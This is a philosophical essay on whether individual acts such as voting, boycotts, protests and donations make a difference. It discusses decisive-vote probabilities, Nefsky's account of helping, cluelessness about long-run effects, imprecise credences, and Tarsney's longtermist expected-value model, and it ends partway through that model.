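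Nye (2024) defends the view that reasons to vote, boycott or organise should depend on the expected benefits. Someone who holds this view can accept Budolfson's arithmetic where it applies and conclude that only some boycotts are worth joining. Kagan's reasoning works best where results come in steps and people have little idea how close the next step is. Budolfson's objection is strongest for mass markets with steady sales and plenty of waste. Neither argument is needed for a gift to a charity that treats one more patient for each extra donation, and Budolfson says that feeling powerless in such cases is a mistake.

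### The chance of casting the deciding vote

In an election everybody knows the threshold and officials count the acts, so it is possible to put numbers on one person's influence. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, considers a voter who gives everyone's interests equal weight. Let N be the number of citizens, b the average benefit to each of them if the better candidate wins, c the cost of voting, and d the chance that her vote makes or breaks a tie. If a coin toss settles ties, a decisive vote raises the better candidate's chance by only a half. So she should vote if

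½ × b × N × d > c.

If one vote has at least a 1 in N chance of deciding an election, where N is the number of citizens, voting is worthwhile whenever the average benefit per citizen of electing the better candidate is more than twice the cost of voting. Barnett thinks that condition is often met. The United States government collects about $10,000 a year for each citizen, so a candidate who would spend it 5% more efficiently is worth $500 per citizen, which is much more than it costs most people to vote.

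Whether d is anywhere near 1/N is more controversial. The philosopher Jason Brennan imagined 122,293,322 voters, each with a 50.5% chance of choosing a candidate whose victory would be worth $33 billion. On his figures, the expected value of one more vote for her is about $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰. Barnett traces this tiny number to a model that treats votes as independent tosses of a slightly biased coin. With so many tosses, the random variation nearly cancels out, so the model makes it practically certain that the candidate will get between 50.4% and 50.6% of the vote, and no pollster can be that sure. If each voter's chance were exactly 50%, the same model would make a vote worth over a million dollars. Brennan's voter has almost no influence because, like Solnit's optimist, she starts out practically certain of the result.

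Barnett's own estimate assumes much less. Suppose a million other people vote and the underdog has a 10% chance of winning. Favourites who lost US Senate races from 2010 to 2018 came within ten percentage points about 92% of the time, but Barnett assumes only that half of losing favourites come this close. That leaves a 5% chance that the favourite gets between 45% and 50% of the vote, a range that covers 50,000 possible totals. If a tie is at least as likely as any other total in the range, its probability is at least 0.05 ÷ 50,000, or one in a million. In general, d is at least 10u/N, where u is the underdog's chance of winning, so in an even contest it is at least 5/N.

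Statisticians have also estimated d from forecasts, because large elections almost never end in a tie. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, showed how to use forecasting models to estimate the probability of such events. In an American presidential election, a voter's chance of deciding the outcome is the probability that their state is necessary for an Electoral College win, multiplied by the probability that the state is tied if so. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, calculated this a week before the 2008 election. The average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance, and voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado had about a 1 in 10 million chance. The forecaster pakremp did the same calculation for 2016. New Hampshire had a 4% chance of being necessary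 and a 1 in 40,000 chance of a tie if so, which gave its voters a 1 in a million chance.

These chances are tiny, but the stakes are large. Using Barnett's $500 per person and about 300 million Americans, a 1 in 60 million chance is worth ½ × $500 × 300 million ÷ 60 million = $1,250 to the country. But the voter may be wrong about which candidate is better. If she is 75% sure, and a wrong vote would do as much harm as a right one would do good, the figure halves to $625. If she is 55% sure, it falls to $125.

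An average also hides large differences between voters. Andrew Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, reports a lower bound by the philosopher Toby Ord that resembles Barnett's, but says in the comments that a tie in California is much less likely than 1 in 20 million. This is consistent with both bounds, which depend on the underdog having a real chance. *Why You Should Probably Not Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020) adds that a voter who decides her state may still not decide the presidency.

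Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem*, dispute the assumption that a tie is at least as likely as a narrow loss. Suppose a candidate is heading for 52%, but 4% of the electorate will vote as a guru tells them, and the guru may change his mind. The candidate will probably get about 52% or about 48%, and 50% is less likely than either. Liron and Enoch give evidence that late swings and systematic polling errors happen, but not of how often. Their objection undermines Barnett's guarantee without supporting Brennan's numbers, because a tie would be out of the question only if the forecast were accurate to well under two points whichever way the guru went.

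The voting argument therefore applies to competitive elections with high stakes and a voter who has good grounds for her choice. One marcher's influence is harder to estimate, because a march has no published threshold for success and governments respond to more than the number of marchers. Any estimate has to start from studies of what protests have achieved.

### Helping without making the difference

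All these replies rely on some chance, however small, that one person's act changes the result. Julia Nefsky thinks an act can help even without such a chance. Her *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023) uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Ten thousand men in a desert are painfully thirsty, and ten thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart bound for them. One pint gives each man an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, which seems too little for anyone to feel.

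Kagan would deny that the example is possible. He discusses a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which supposedly makes no difference that the victim can feel. With no switches on, the victim says he is in no pain. If he can never tell one setting from the next, he must give the same answer at every setting, including all thousand switches, when he is in agony. So at least one switch must make a difference he can feel, and the example becomes another threshold case. Nefsky has replied that there may be no precise fact about where harm begins. Nye argues that expected-value reasoning would still work in that case.

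Nefsky's alternative depends on a distinction, drawn in Nefsky (2016) in *Featured Philosop-her*, between contributions that make progress towards an outcome and superfluous ones, which are causally involved but useless. Her later examples suggest how to tell them apart. If a machine is going to fill the cart anyway, adding a pint is useless. If granola bars cost $4 and two people have put $15 into a machine that gives no change, a third person's quarter won't buy the hungry hikers another bar. In the original desert case, the men's relief is still undecided and depends on how much water people give, so a pint can be part of what brings it about.

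This fits how campaigners talk about doing their bit, and it also explains why they should care how they take part. Nefsky says that if the only point of giving a pint of water were to show solidarity, holding a banner would do just as well, but if everyone held banners instead, the men would stay thirsty.

But the account gives little idea of how strong the reason is. Suppose you can pour your pint into the cart, where it will make no difference to how anyone feels, or give it to a thirsty person at the roadside. You should surely give it to the thirsty person. Or suppose you could help with either of two carts. To choose between them, you need to know where a pint is likelier to do some good, which is again a question about making a difference. Fanciullo raises a more basic doubt in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, arguing that Nefsky's account gives the wrong results in some cases, and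 that if people do have a reason to act when they seem unable to make a difference, it is not the one she identifies. Nefsky's proposal is most useful for efforts whose outcome is open and whose parts are too small to trace, but it doesn't help a person with one free evening choose which of them to join.

### Kant and the chicken sandwich

Even someone who has decided what she ought to do may find it hard to keep doing it when her contribution seems to make no difference. Chignell's *Inefficacy, Despair, and Difference-Making* compares two consumers who think factory farming is wrong. Oppy learns that his purchases almost certainly change nothing, and becomes an opportunist who buys what he likes. The other consumer, whom Chignell calls Hope, has reasons that do not depend on results for avoiding factory-farmed products, such as not wanting to be complicit. But the long odds discourage her,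 and in time she loses the resolve to do what she still thinks is right, a state Chignell calls despair.

He takes his remedy from Immanuel Kant, who thought that even a righteous atheist would give up without some trust that justice would prevail. Kant concluded that people may have faith in God on moral grounds, as long as the evidence does not settle whether God exists. Chignell's secular version goes roughly like this:

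1. Hope ought not to buy the chicken sandwich.
2. Unless she can hope that abstaining will make a significant difference, she will become discouraged and give in.
3. So she has a moral reason to keep that hope.
4. A hope that can sustain her requires her to believe that the difference is really possible.
5. So she may rely on something that would make it possible, provided that the evidence leaves the matter open.

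A woman deciding whether to buy a chicken sandwich could reason that hers might be the one that triggers an order for 5,000 more chickens. Chignell grants that this is possible, but he thinks most people would find it hard to keep such a remote chance in mind, especially in a bar. She could believe that her choice will cause many others to follow it, but she is no celebrity, and the evidence is against it. He suggests instead that she may trust that her abstaining is strong evidence that many other people, somewhere and at some time, will abstain for the same reasons. She has this evidence only if she actually abstains.

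The proposal has two weaknesses. One person's choice is a sample of one, so it is doubtful that it can be strong evidence about a significant number of strangers. And, as with the library petition, a sign that others will abstain does not make them abstain. Chignell can accept this because he is explaining how the boycotter might keep up her resolve, and she already has a reason to abstain. If he is right about how people lose heart, his argument covers boycotters like her. It may not work for someone who joins a campaign only because she wants it to win. The thought that many others are joining may encourage her, but it may also suggest that they can win without her.

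## Can consequences that no one can foresee give a reason to act?

Marchers and boycotters know what result they want, even if they doubt that their own part makes a difference. Solnit's fourth premise, that what people do matters even if they never learn how, also covers people who have much less idea what their actions could achieve. She offers this as encouragement, but unforeseeable effects may as easily be bad as good. Going to a meeting tonight may leave one stranger better off in fifty years and another worse off. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness, which means having no idea which of two acts would have the better consequences overall.

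### The bandit who spared Hitler's ancestor

The philosopher James Lenman made the problem famous in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). In his story, set in what is now southern Germany in about 100 BC, a bandit called Richard has killed everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If only consequences matter, it seems that Richard should have killed her, though he could not have known this.

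Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, repeats a possible real example of unforeseeable consequences, told by Max Tremmel, a priest who was director of music at Passau cathedral. Tremmel said that his predecessor, Johann Kühberger, told him he had rescued Hitler from drowning in the Danube when they were both boys. The story is second-hand and may not be true. But if it is, Mogensen points out, the same consequences also follow from much more ordinary events, such as whatever led Kühberger's parents to meet.

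MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) raise the possibility that Hitler's birth was not necessary for the Holocaust. That might clear Richard of responsibility, but Lenman's argument requires only that ordinary acts have some large effects, good or bad, in the distant future. There is a simple reason to think that they do.

### How a few seconds change who is born

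Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, describes someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady across a road. Both of them then reach each later point of their journeys at a slightly different time, so they delay other people by a few seconds, and those people delay others. Some people in this chain will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds almost certainly means that a different sperm reaches the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child does is then partly a result of helping the old lady, and so is the absence of whatever the other child would have done. The number of people whose existence depends on that act grows with each generation.

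Walking past the old lady or spending the day in bed also changes who will live in the 23rd century, so nobody can avoid having such effects by declining to act.

G. E. Moore in 1903 and J. J. C. Smart in 1973 both suggested that people can ignore remote effects because they die away, which Smart compared to ripples on a pond. Greaves thinks this is implausible, since the difference between one child's whole life and another's is usually larger than the good of one safe crossing. (Whether the results that people aim at fade with time is a separate question.)

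### Better in fact and better in expectation

Greaves distinguishes two ways of comparing acts that Lenman's story conflates. One act is better *in fact* than another if its consequences, through all time, would be better. It is better *in expectation* if it has the higher expected value, given what the person deciding has reason to believe. Killing Angie may have been better in fact, but sparing her was better in expectation, since Richard knew killing her would end her life and had no reason to think it would prevent a genocide.

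Lenman's argument is very damaging to any theory on which the right act is the one that actually turns out better. The MIT notes describe a striking consequence. When Hitler started the Holocaust, he changed who would be born afterwards on an enormous scale. So on such a theory, nobody can tell whether he acted wrongly. But everybody can tell that he did, so the theory must be false.

Silva, in *Debunking Objective Consequentialism*, reaches a similar result using the theory of knowledge. Many philosophers hold that nobody can know, just from the odds, that a lottery ticket will lose, because it could so easily have won. On Silva's view, if rightness depended on long-run results, beliefs about which acts are right would have the same defect, and we would not even be justified in holding them. This is a serious problem for a theory of rightness, but a smaller one for somebody who has to choose.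 People can sensibly decline to buy a lottery ticket without knowing that it would lose, as long as they know it is a bad bet.

### Why unseen effects do not cancel out

In a 1998 book that Silva quotes, Kagan wrote that when deciding how to act, we can let the tiny chance of an unforeseen disaster cancel the tiny chance of something unforeseen and wonderful. A few philosophers have defended the stronger claim that the unforeseen good and bad consequences themselves cancel out over time. Greaves rejects that claim using the mathematics of random walks.

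Suppose that helping the old lady does a foreseen good of 1 and also has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each independent of the others and equally likely to be +1 or −1. Their total is like the number of heads minus tails in 10,000 coin tosses. It will probably be small compared with 10,000, but it will be exactly zero only about 0.8% of the time. For a large number n of such effects, the average size of the total, ignoring its sign, is about √(2n/π). With n = 10,000 that is about 80, far more than the foreseen benefit.

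| Number of unseen effects | Typical size of their total | Chance that helping is better in fact | Expected value of helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 54% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 50.4% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 800 | 50.04% | 1 |

The third column approaches 50% as the number of effects rises. Greaves accepts this, and says that for any two acts, nobody is justified in being much more than 50% confident that one is in fact better than the other.

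The last column doesn't change because the expected value of each unseen effect is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, and 10,000 zeros add up to zero. Expected values add in this way even if the effects depend on one another, although the figure of 80 requires them to be independent. So the expected value of helping is still the foreseen 1.

Suppose two sealed envelopes each contain an unknown and possibly huge sum of money. Nobody has any idea which contains more, but one has a pound coin taped to the outside, so that one is the better choice. It is hardly more likely than the other to be worth more, but on average you will be a pound better off.

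One has no influence over an effect that is equally likely whether or not one acts, however large the effect may be. This both weakens and helps Solnit's argument, because such effects give no reason to go to the meeting but also no reason to stay away for fear of some unimaginable harm.

### The principle of indifference

All of this depends on the assumption that the unseen effects are equally likely in either direction, and Lenman denies that we are entitled to make it. The assumption seems to rest on the principle of indifference, according to which a person with no more reason to believe one possibility than another should have the same credence in both.

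Stated that generally, the principle contradicts itself. Greaves gives the example of drawing a book from a shelf when all you know is that each cover is a single colour. You have no evidence about whether the cover is red or not red, so by the principle your credence in red should be ½. But you also have no evidence about whether it is red, blue, green, yellow or some other colour, so your credence in red should be much lower. Many philosophers have rejected the principle because of such cases.

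Greaves replies that the puzzle refutes only the unrestricted principle. Someone who is 90% confident that a future dictator would result from helping the old lady rather than from walking past, and who admits to having no reason for this, is clearly irrational. Every story in which helping leads to the dictator has an equally plausible counterpart in which walking past does. The possibilities in the book example have no such natural pairing. Greaves also argues that nobody really gives up this kind of reasoning. Calculating what a medical test implies requires a starting assumption about how likely the illness was, and researchers standardly use one that favours no possibility over another. She admits that nobody has yet worked out how to state the restricted principle. This is a gap in the theory, but I would be surprised if anyone's credences about the old lady depended on filling it.

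A consequentialist could also reply without any principle, by asking the objector for a reason. The child you save may have a monstrous descendant, but this counts against saving the child only if someone monstrous is more likely to be born if the child lives than if the child drowns. Until somebody shows this, the estimate of one life saved stands. This reply is more modest than Greaves's because it shows only that we may ignore the unseen effects, while she thinks we are rationally required to give them no weight.

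Lenman also objects that even if the foreseen good is all we have to go on, it is a tiny part of an act's total consequences, so a consequentialist's reason to save a life must be extremely weak. The MIT notes give the good answer that one human life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake, so the strength of the reason depends on how much good we foresee, not on its share of the total.

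### Patterns of action

A 50.4% chance that a good deed actually does good may still seem disappointingly low. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, uses statistical theory to argue for more optimism. She thinks we have good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and that we should recommend strategies that follow them.

The same simple model shows how this could work. Suppose people help old ladies across roads many times, and each act produces a foreseen good of 1 and a separate batch of 10,000 random effects. The foreseen good grows in proportion to the number of acts, but the typical size of the unseen total grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 acts, the foreseen good is 100 and the unseen total is typically about 800. After 10,000 acts, the figures are 10,000 and 8,000, and after a million, they are 1,000,000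 and 80,000. By then the habit has almost certainly done more good than harm.

The result holds only if the unseen effects of different acts are independent and there are enough acts for the foreseen benefits to outgrow those effects. Real acts may each have far more than 10,000 unseen effects, which would take far more repetitions to overcome. Burch-Brown notes that it is hard to say exactly when small influences cancel out, though they evidently do in cases such as dice. Her argument therefore supports widely shared habits better than it supports any single act. It doesn't support a habit whose foreseen benefit is zero, because the total foreseen benefit stays at zero however often people repeat it.

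### Whether there is anything to be ignorant of

Calling an act "better in fact" assumes that there is a fact about what would have happened otherwise. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, doubts that there is one when the consequences stretch over centuries. Suppose you helped an old lady instead of going to the pub. Hájek finds it laughable to say that if you had gone to the pub, the next coin someone tossed would have landed heads, and equally laughable to say that it would have landed tails. If coin tosses are a matter of chance, neither claim is true. The same goes for claims about which sperm would have reached which egg, and about all the history that would have followed.

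Determinism doesn't help much, because "if you had gone to the pub" does not specify exactly when you would have arrived, and a difference of a millisecond could eventually change who is born. Even if God told you which millisecond would lead to the best future, you couldn't time your arrival that precisely. Hájek calls this problem clumsiness, and thinks it is worse than cluelessness.

Other philosophers believe there are facts about what would have happened, down to the last detail. But if Hájek is right, it is misleading to say of the very long run that "we may never know what difference we made", because there is no answer to know. He suggests that consequentialists compare probabilities instead. He imagines a psychopath who connects a doomsday device to a fair coin. Doing this is wrong because there is a 50% chance that billions of people would die, even though it isn't true that they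 would die, since they might not. Someone deciding whether to campaign can compare probabilities too, without any view about alternative histories.

Lenman instead thinks that, insofar as people should care about consequences at all, they should care about the "visible" ones. In practice, this is much the same as acting on foreseeable effects, but it seems wrong to me as a claim about what matters. Suppose you have to press one of two identical buttons, and one of them will flood a city. You have no reason to prefer either button, but you should badly want to know which is which and be horrified if you press the wrong one.

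### When there are reasons on both sides

So far the unseen effects have been ones that nobody has any reason to expect from one act rather than another. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is no problem for decisions. What worries her is complex cluelessness, in which

1. there are some reasons to think that the unforeseen consequences of one act will tend to be much better,
2. there are also some reasons to think that those of the other act will tend to be much better, and
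3. it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is giving money to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets. The nets save children's lives, and researchers can estimate how many. But Mogensen describes how little agreement there is about how saving children affects the size of the population. Some studies find that parents whose children survive have so many fewer children that the population doesn't grow, while others find that it does. A larger population puts more strain on the natural world, but it may also produce more inventions. The political scientist Emily Clough also worries that foreign charities may weaken governments' incentive to run good health services. Whether good or bad overall, these effects could well matter more than the lives saved.

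Protests often have this structure. Suppose the residents who want to keep their village library are thinking of occupying the building. The library, worth 1,000 hours to them, now has a 0.3 chance of staying open. If the occupation wins public support, the chance will rise to 0.5. If it provokes a backlash, the chance will fall to 0.1. The residents would also enjoy the occupation, to the value of 20 hours after allowing for the trouble. If p is the probability that it wins support, its expected value compared with doing nothing is

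200p − 200(1 − p) + 20 = 400p − 180 hours.

They should go ahead if p is above 0.45, so they need to estimate p. One resident says that local papers love a story about pensioners and books. Another says that the councillors hate to look as though they are giving in to pressure. Both are real considerations and, unlike the two stories about the dictator, they are not mirror images of each other.

Greaves denies that inconclusive arguments require equal credences, so on this view the residents need not set p at 0.5 and conclude that they should occupy the library. The principle of indifference applies where the evidence is symmetrical, and here it isn't. There is a lot of evidence of different kinds, with no agreed way of adding it up.

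### Imprecise credences

One response is that a rational person has to settle on some number for p, by whatever means, and then act on it. Greaves says this may be right in the end. The main alternative is that the residents' credence should be imprecise, represented by a set of probabilities instead of one, for example everything from 0.3 to 0.7. The expected value of the occupation then ranges from −60 to +100 hours.

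This is different from a tie, in which the residents would be indifferent and any small bonus would settle the choice. If somebody brings the occupation a cake worth 10 hours of pleasure, the occupation's expected value still runs from −50 to +110, and the residents are no nearer a decision.

Philosophers disagree about how to act on imprecise credences. On a permissive rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability in the set, so the residents may occupy the library or stay at home. On a restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative has a higher expected value on any probability in the set, so both choices are wrong. On another view, there is no definite answer about whether either choice is permissible. Greaves tentatively thinks this last view best explains why such decisions feel so uncomfortable, since one has to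 act without a definite answer.

Mogensen applies a version of the permissive rule, known as the maximality rule, to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation and Make-A-Wish, an American charity that grants wishes to critically ill children. A wish costs about $7,500 on average, while the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the malaria charity could save a young child's life for about $4,500. Yet Mogensen argues that even an impartial donor who wants only to do the most good need not prefer the malaria charity if her credences are imprecise and she follows the maximality rule. The long-run effects are so large, and so hard to estimate, that some reasonable set of probabilities will favor Make-A-Wish. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million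 lives. The foreseeable difference between the two charities is negligible compared with stakes that large.

But the maximality rule has a drawback, which Mogensen illustrates with an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose you think a statement's probability could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. You are offered a bet that pays $15 if the statement is false and loses $10 if it is true, and then a second bet with the results reversed. Taking both guarantees you $5, but the rule allows you to refuse each of them. An alternative rule ranks options by their worst expected value, but this requires extreme pessimism. The residents would stay at home because the occupation *might* have an expected value of −60 hours. Mogensen doesn't insist on the maximality rule. He is inclined to think that the malaria charity is better, but he knows of no good theory that shows why.

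Defenders of expected value can again say that we should act on the foreseeable good until somebody produces a better estimate. I find this less convincing here than in the old lady's case, because people have offered several reasons on the other side, which nobody had done in hers. Still, Greaves points out that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people make these choices without feeling paralysed. Perhaps donors should be no more troubled than people making those choices.

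Unlike Mogensen's donor, the residents have a good chance of narrowing the range of probabilities. They can ask what happened in other villages or sound out a sympathetic councillor. They can also choose a different tactic, such as a petition. If everyone agrees that a petition might help a little and could hardly annoy anybody, it is better than doing nothing on every probability in the set. Under the maximality rule, they may not then stay at home, though the rule leaves open whether they should organise a petition or occupy the building. This argument works as long as they consider only the library. Once they include the effects on the next thousand years, the petition becomes as hard to assess as everything else.

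### Where simple cluelessness ends

Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is therefore a bigger problem than Greaves believes. There is certainly some reason to doubt the distinction. Saving a pregnant woman's life, as the bandit does in Lenman's supposedly simple case, tends to increase the population. So does distributing bednets, Greaves's main example of a complex case. Even helping someone across a road may have systematic effects, if kindness spreads or if traffic delays are bad for people.

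It seems better to apply the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness to effects than to whole acts. Some effects of sparing Angie could equally have gone either way, such as which of her descendants would be a tyrant, and these possibilities cancel out. Others, such as a larger population, do not cancel out, because the reasons bearing on them are lopsided. On this view, Greaves is right about one component of nearly every act, but hardly any act is a purely simple case, so cluelessness is hard to confine to charitable giving.

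### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Even an imprecise credence requires some concept of the thing it is about. Richard the bandit could not have given any probability to a Nazi state, because he had no concept of one. Philosophers call this unawareness, and it adds to the difficulty. Jim Buhler (2025), in *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal cluelessness*, argues that even Mogensen understates our uncertainty by leaving out things about which we should be severely clueless. Anthony DiGiovanni, in essays from 2025, argues that unawareness in particular is a serious obstacle for people who try to choose whatever does the most good for everyone.

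Suppose the residents have listed every result of the occupation they can think of and agreed on an expected value of +20 hours. They then admit a 10% chance that the most important result will be one they haven't listed. If the average value of that result could be anywhere from −500 to +500 hours, the expected value of the occupation could be anywhere from 0.9 × 20 − 50 = −32 to 0.9 × 20 + 50 = +68 hours, so even a modest allowance for surprises makes its sign uncertain again.

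It may be reasonable to assume that surprises are as likely to be good as bad, and so to count them as zero, but only if the residents have no evidence about what they tend to overlook. The possibilities that people think of are not a random sample. Campaigners spend a lot of time imagining how a campaign might succeed, while their opponents imagine how it might go wrong. If the residents know that they tend to overlook harms, they have reason to expect the surprises to be bad on balance, and should lower their estimate. Solnit's pessimists, who overlook ways of succeeding, should raise theirs.

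### Effects of a foreseeable kind

Solnit's claim that what we do matters, even if we never learn how, is true in a way that gives no encouragement to act, because spending an evening on the sofa will also change who is alive in 200 years.

But people who cannot foresee a particular effect can often still foresee its kind. For decisions, Greaves counts even a very unlikely effect as foreseeable if the act changes its probability in a definite direction. Suppose the residents save their library, and one of them wonders whether to spend an hour writing an account of how they did it. She has no idea who will read it, if anyone does, and she will almost certainly never find out whether it did any good. She thinks there is one chance in 500 that it will help another village save a library worth 1,000 hours to its people, and one in 2,000 that it will mislead a village into losing one. The expected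 gain is 1,000/500 − 1,000/2,000 = 1.5 hours, which is more than the hour she would spend, so she should write it.

This is surely closer to what Solnit has in mind when she writes about people whose influence came after their deaths. But the resident is justified in spending the hour because she has reason to think her account is more likely to help than to mislead. If she had reason to think the opposite, she should not write it, even though she would know just as little about her future readers.

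## Do the effects of an act last, fade or grow?

A resident who writes up how her village saved its library may help another village save one. How much good that does depends on how long the second library stays open and whether it would have survived without her. Some philosophers have thought the effects of any act fade with time, while others think they keep growing.

### Ripples on a pond

The argument that effects fade comes from Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore argued that the further ahead one looks, the more events depend on circumstances that would have been the same whatever one had done. A large change in one place therefore ends as "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area". Most things of great importance are large and local, so the late effects of two different acts are probably about equally good. He offered this tentatively, as the kind of thing that must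 be true for judgements of right and wrong to be even probable. Smart was more confident, and wrote that remote consequences "rapidly approximate to zero".

Greaves's case of the old lady counts against the idea that an act's effects fade, because changes in who is born multiply. If every changed person led to two changed people in the next generation, one changed birth would lead to over a million changed people after twenty generations.

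In *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, Shiller points out that Moore was wrong to infer that an event with many causes cannot depend much on any one of them. A particular child has thousands of causes and would not exist if any of them had been different. Moore could hardly have known this, since he was writing before most people had heard of genetics.

### Shuffling the deck

Shiller nevertheless defends something close to Moore's conclusion. If nature contains real chance, an act leads to vastly many possible futures, each with its own probability, and it matters in the long run only if it changes the probabilities of the kinds of future that people care about. To measure the change, Shiller adds up the differences in the probability of each outcome and halves the total. Throwing a coin so that it lands heads 60% of the time instead of 50% gives (0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.1, which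 is the thrower's influence on the result. Buying one brand of cereal would be momentous if it shifted the probability of a genocide in the next century by 0.02, but not if it shifted it by 10⁻²⁰.

He compares history to a deck of cards. Putting the three of diamonds on top before a fair shuffle does not change the probability of drawing any particular card afterwards. When the bandit Richard spared Angie, he made it possible for her descendant Hitler to be born. But the battles, plagues and chance meetings of the next two thousand years or so acted like a shuffle, so a figure like Hitler may have been just as likely if she had died.

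The full argument runs as follows:

1. A large random sample usually resembles the population it comes from.
2. The futures that a routine act leaves open are like a random sample of the futures that were open before.
3. If chance events are common, that sample is enormous.
4. So whichever routine act a person chooses, the futures left open will contain much the same mixture of good and bad.

The first premise is ordinary statistics, and the argument depends mostly on the second. Shiller gives three reasons for it. One is that the effects of an act depend on coincidences, just as the final position of a die depends on how it hits the others in the cup. Another is that later events are just as powerful as the act and can undo what it did. The third is that an act would have to push in the same direction through histories that have almost nothing in common. In some of the futures open to Angie,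 the Mongols conquer much of the world, and in others the Sasanian empire of Persia spreads across Africa. Her descendants would have the usual range of human genes, so there is no reason to expect them to make dictators more likely in all of these worlds.

Shiller illustrates the second reason with two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and one that lands tails 98% of the time. You toss one of them. If it lands the way it is biased, you toss it again, and if not, you switch to the other. Your choice of starting coin changes the chance of heads on the first toss by 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. Each further toss multiplies this difference by 0.96, so by the 100th toss it is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 0.017, and the starting coin has almost no effect.

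To support his third premise, Shiller has to show that there are far more possible futures than kinds of future worth telling apart. He rates each second of a life on a scale from −2,000 to 2,000 and adds up the ratings for a quintillion (10¹⁸) lives of eighty years, which gives about 10³¹ possible totals. A deck of cards can be ordered in about 10⁶⁷ ways. If each order led to a different future, one shuffle would allow about 10³⁶ possible futures for every possible total.

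However, a large number of futures is not enough. A poll of ten million people from one region can be badly wrong about the whole country, and the futures that follow the sparing of Angie similarly all share a beginning. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, that this beginning stops mattering. Shiller's reasons are persuasive for anything that many later events can change.

Shiller's argument also requires chance to be part of the basic laws of nature. A coin toss that looks random only because nobody can calculate the result does not count. Shiller says it is unclear whether any events are truly random. If none are, an act has only one possible future, and Greaves is right that a trivial act probably makes a vast difference in the end. Which of them is right hardly affects someone who has to choose, because Greaves gives such effects no weight when the evidence about them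 is symmetrical, and on Shiller's view the real chances are nearly equal as well.

### States that keep themselves going

Shiller limits his claim to routine acts, and his coin example shows why. If each coin landed the way it was biased 99.999% of the time, the starting coin would still decide the hundredth toss in 99.9% of games. So an act can have a lasting influence if it moves the world into a state that tends to persist. Examples include a constitution that is hard to amend, a moral norm that parents teach their children, and the survival of a species, since extinct species do not come back.

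An act's effects can last without mattering. Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, points out that anyone can bury a corrosion-resistant object deep underground and be fairly confident that it will still be there in a million years.

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, separate the things that have to go right. Let T be how long a state of affairs lasts if one acts, ΔT the extra time that it lasts because one acted, and ΔV the extra value. Then

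- significance = ΔV/ΔT, the average value of each extra year,
- persistence = T, and
- contingency = ΔT/T, the share of its duration that is due to the act.

Multiplied together, they give ΔV.

Suppose campaigners win a national law that stops councils closing libraries. The law is worth 2 million hours a year to the public, in the same unit used for the village residents, and it stays in force for 200 years. Without the campaign, parliament would have passed the same law ten years later, and it would have ended on the same date. Significance is then 2 million hours a year, persistence is 200 years, and contingency is 10/200 = 5%. Multiplying the three gives the campaign's value, 20 million hours, which is what the law provides in ten years. Crediting the campaign with all 200 years would overstate its value twentyfold.

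Contingency is the hardest of the three to estimate. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the law would never have passed without the campaign. The expected extra time is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 29 years, and contingency rises to 14.5%, so most of the campaign's expected value comes from the small chance that the law would otherwise never have passed. But if passing the law ten years sooner also meant that parliament repealed it ten years sooner, the campaign would have added no time. Toby Ord raises the same problem about speeding up human progress. In his chapter summary in the online *Summary thread* (2025), he says that the advance has negative value if reaching each milestone earlier also brings forward the end of humanity.

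### How Tarsney weighs a vast future against a fading influence

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a major, or the main, consideration in what we should do now. Its supporters start from how large the future could be, since Earth may stay habitable for 500 million years or more and people may settle other stars. Tarsney weighs that size against the difficulty of having a lasting effect.

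He imagines a philanthropic organisation with $1 million to give. It could fund public health in poor countries, which he estimates would save 333 lives, or about 10,000 years of healthy life. Or it could fund work to reduce the risk that humanity dies out in the next thousand years. For the second option, he counts only the benefits that come after those thousand years.

To estimate how much the money would reduce the risk, he supposes that all of humanity working on the problem for a thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. That would take 10¹⁶ hours of work. A million dollars pays ten people for a year. Their 20,000 hours are two trillionths of the total, so the gift raises the chance of survival by 0.01 × 2 × 10⁻¹² = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He calls this figure p. He thinks it is much too low, and he chose it to make the case for longtermism harder.

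He then allows for events that would make the gift irrelevant. Some later catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway. Or, if humans had died out, another intelligent species might evolve or arrive and take their place. After the first such event, it no longer matters whether the gift worked. If these events happen at a rate of r a year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). The expected value of the gift is therefore

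p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt,

where v(t) is how much better the world is in year t with a civilisation than without one.

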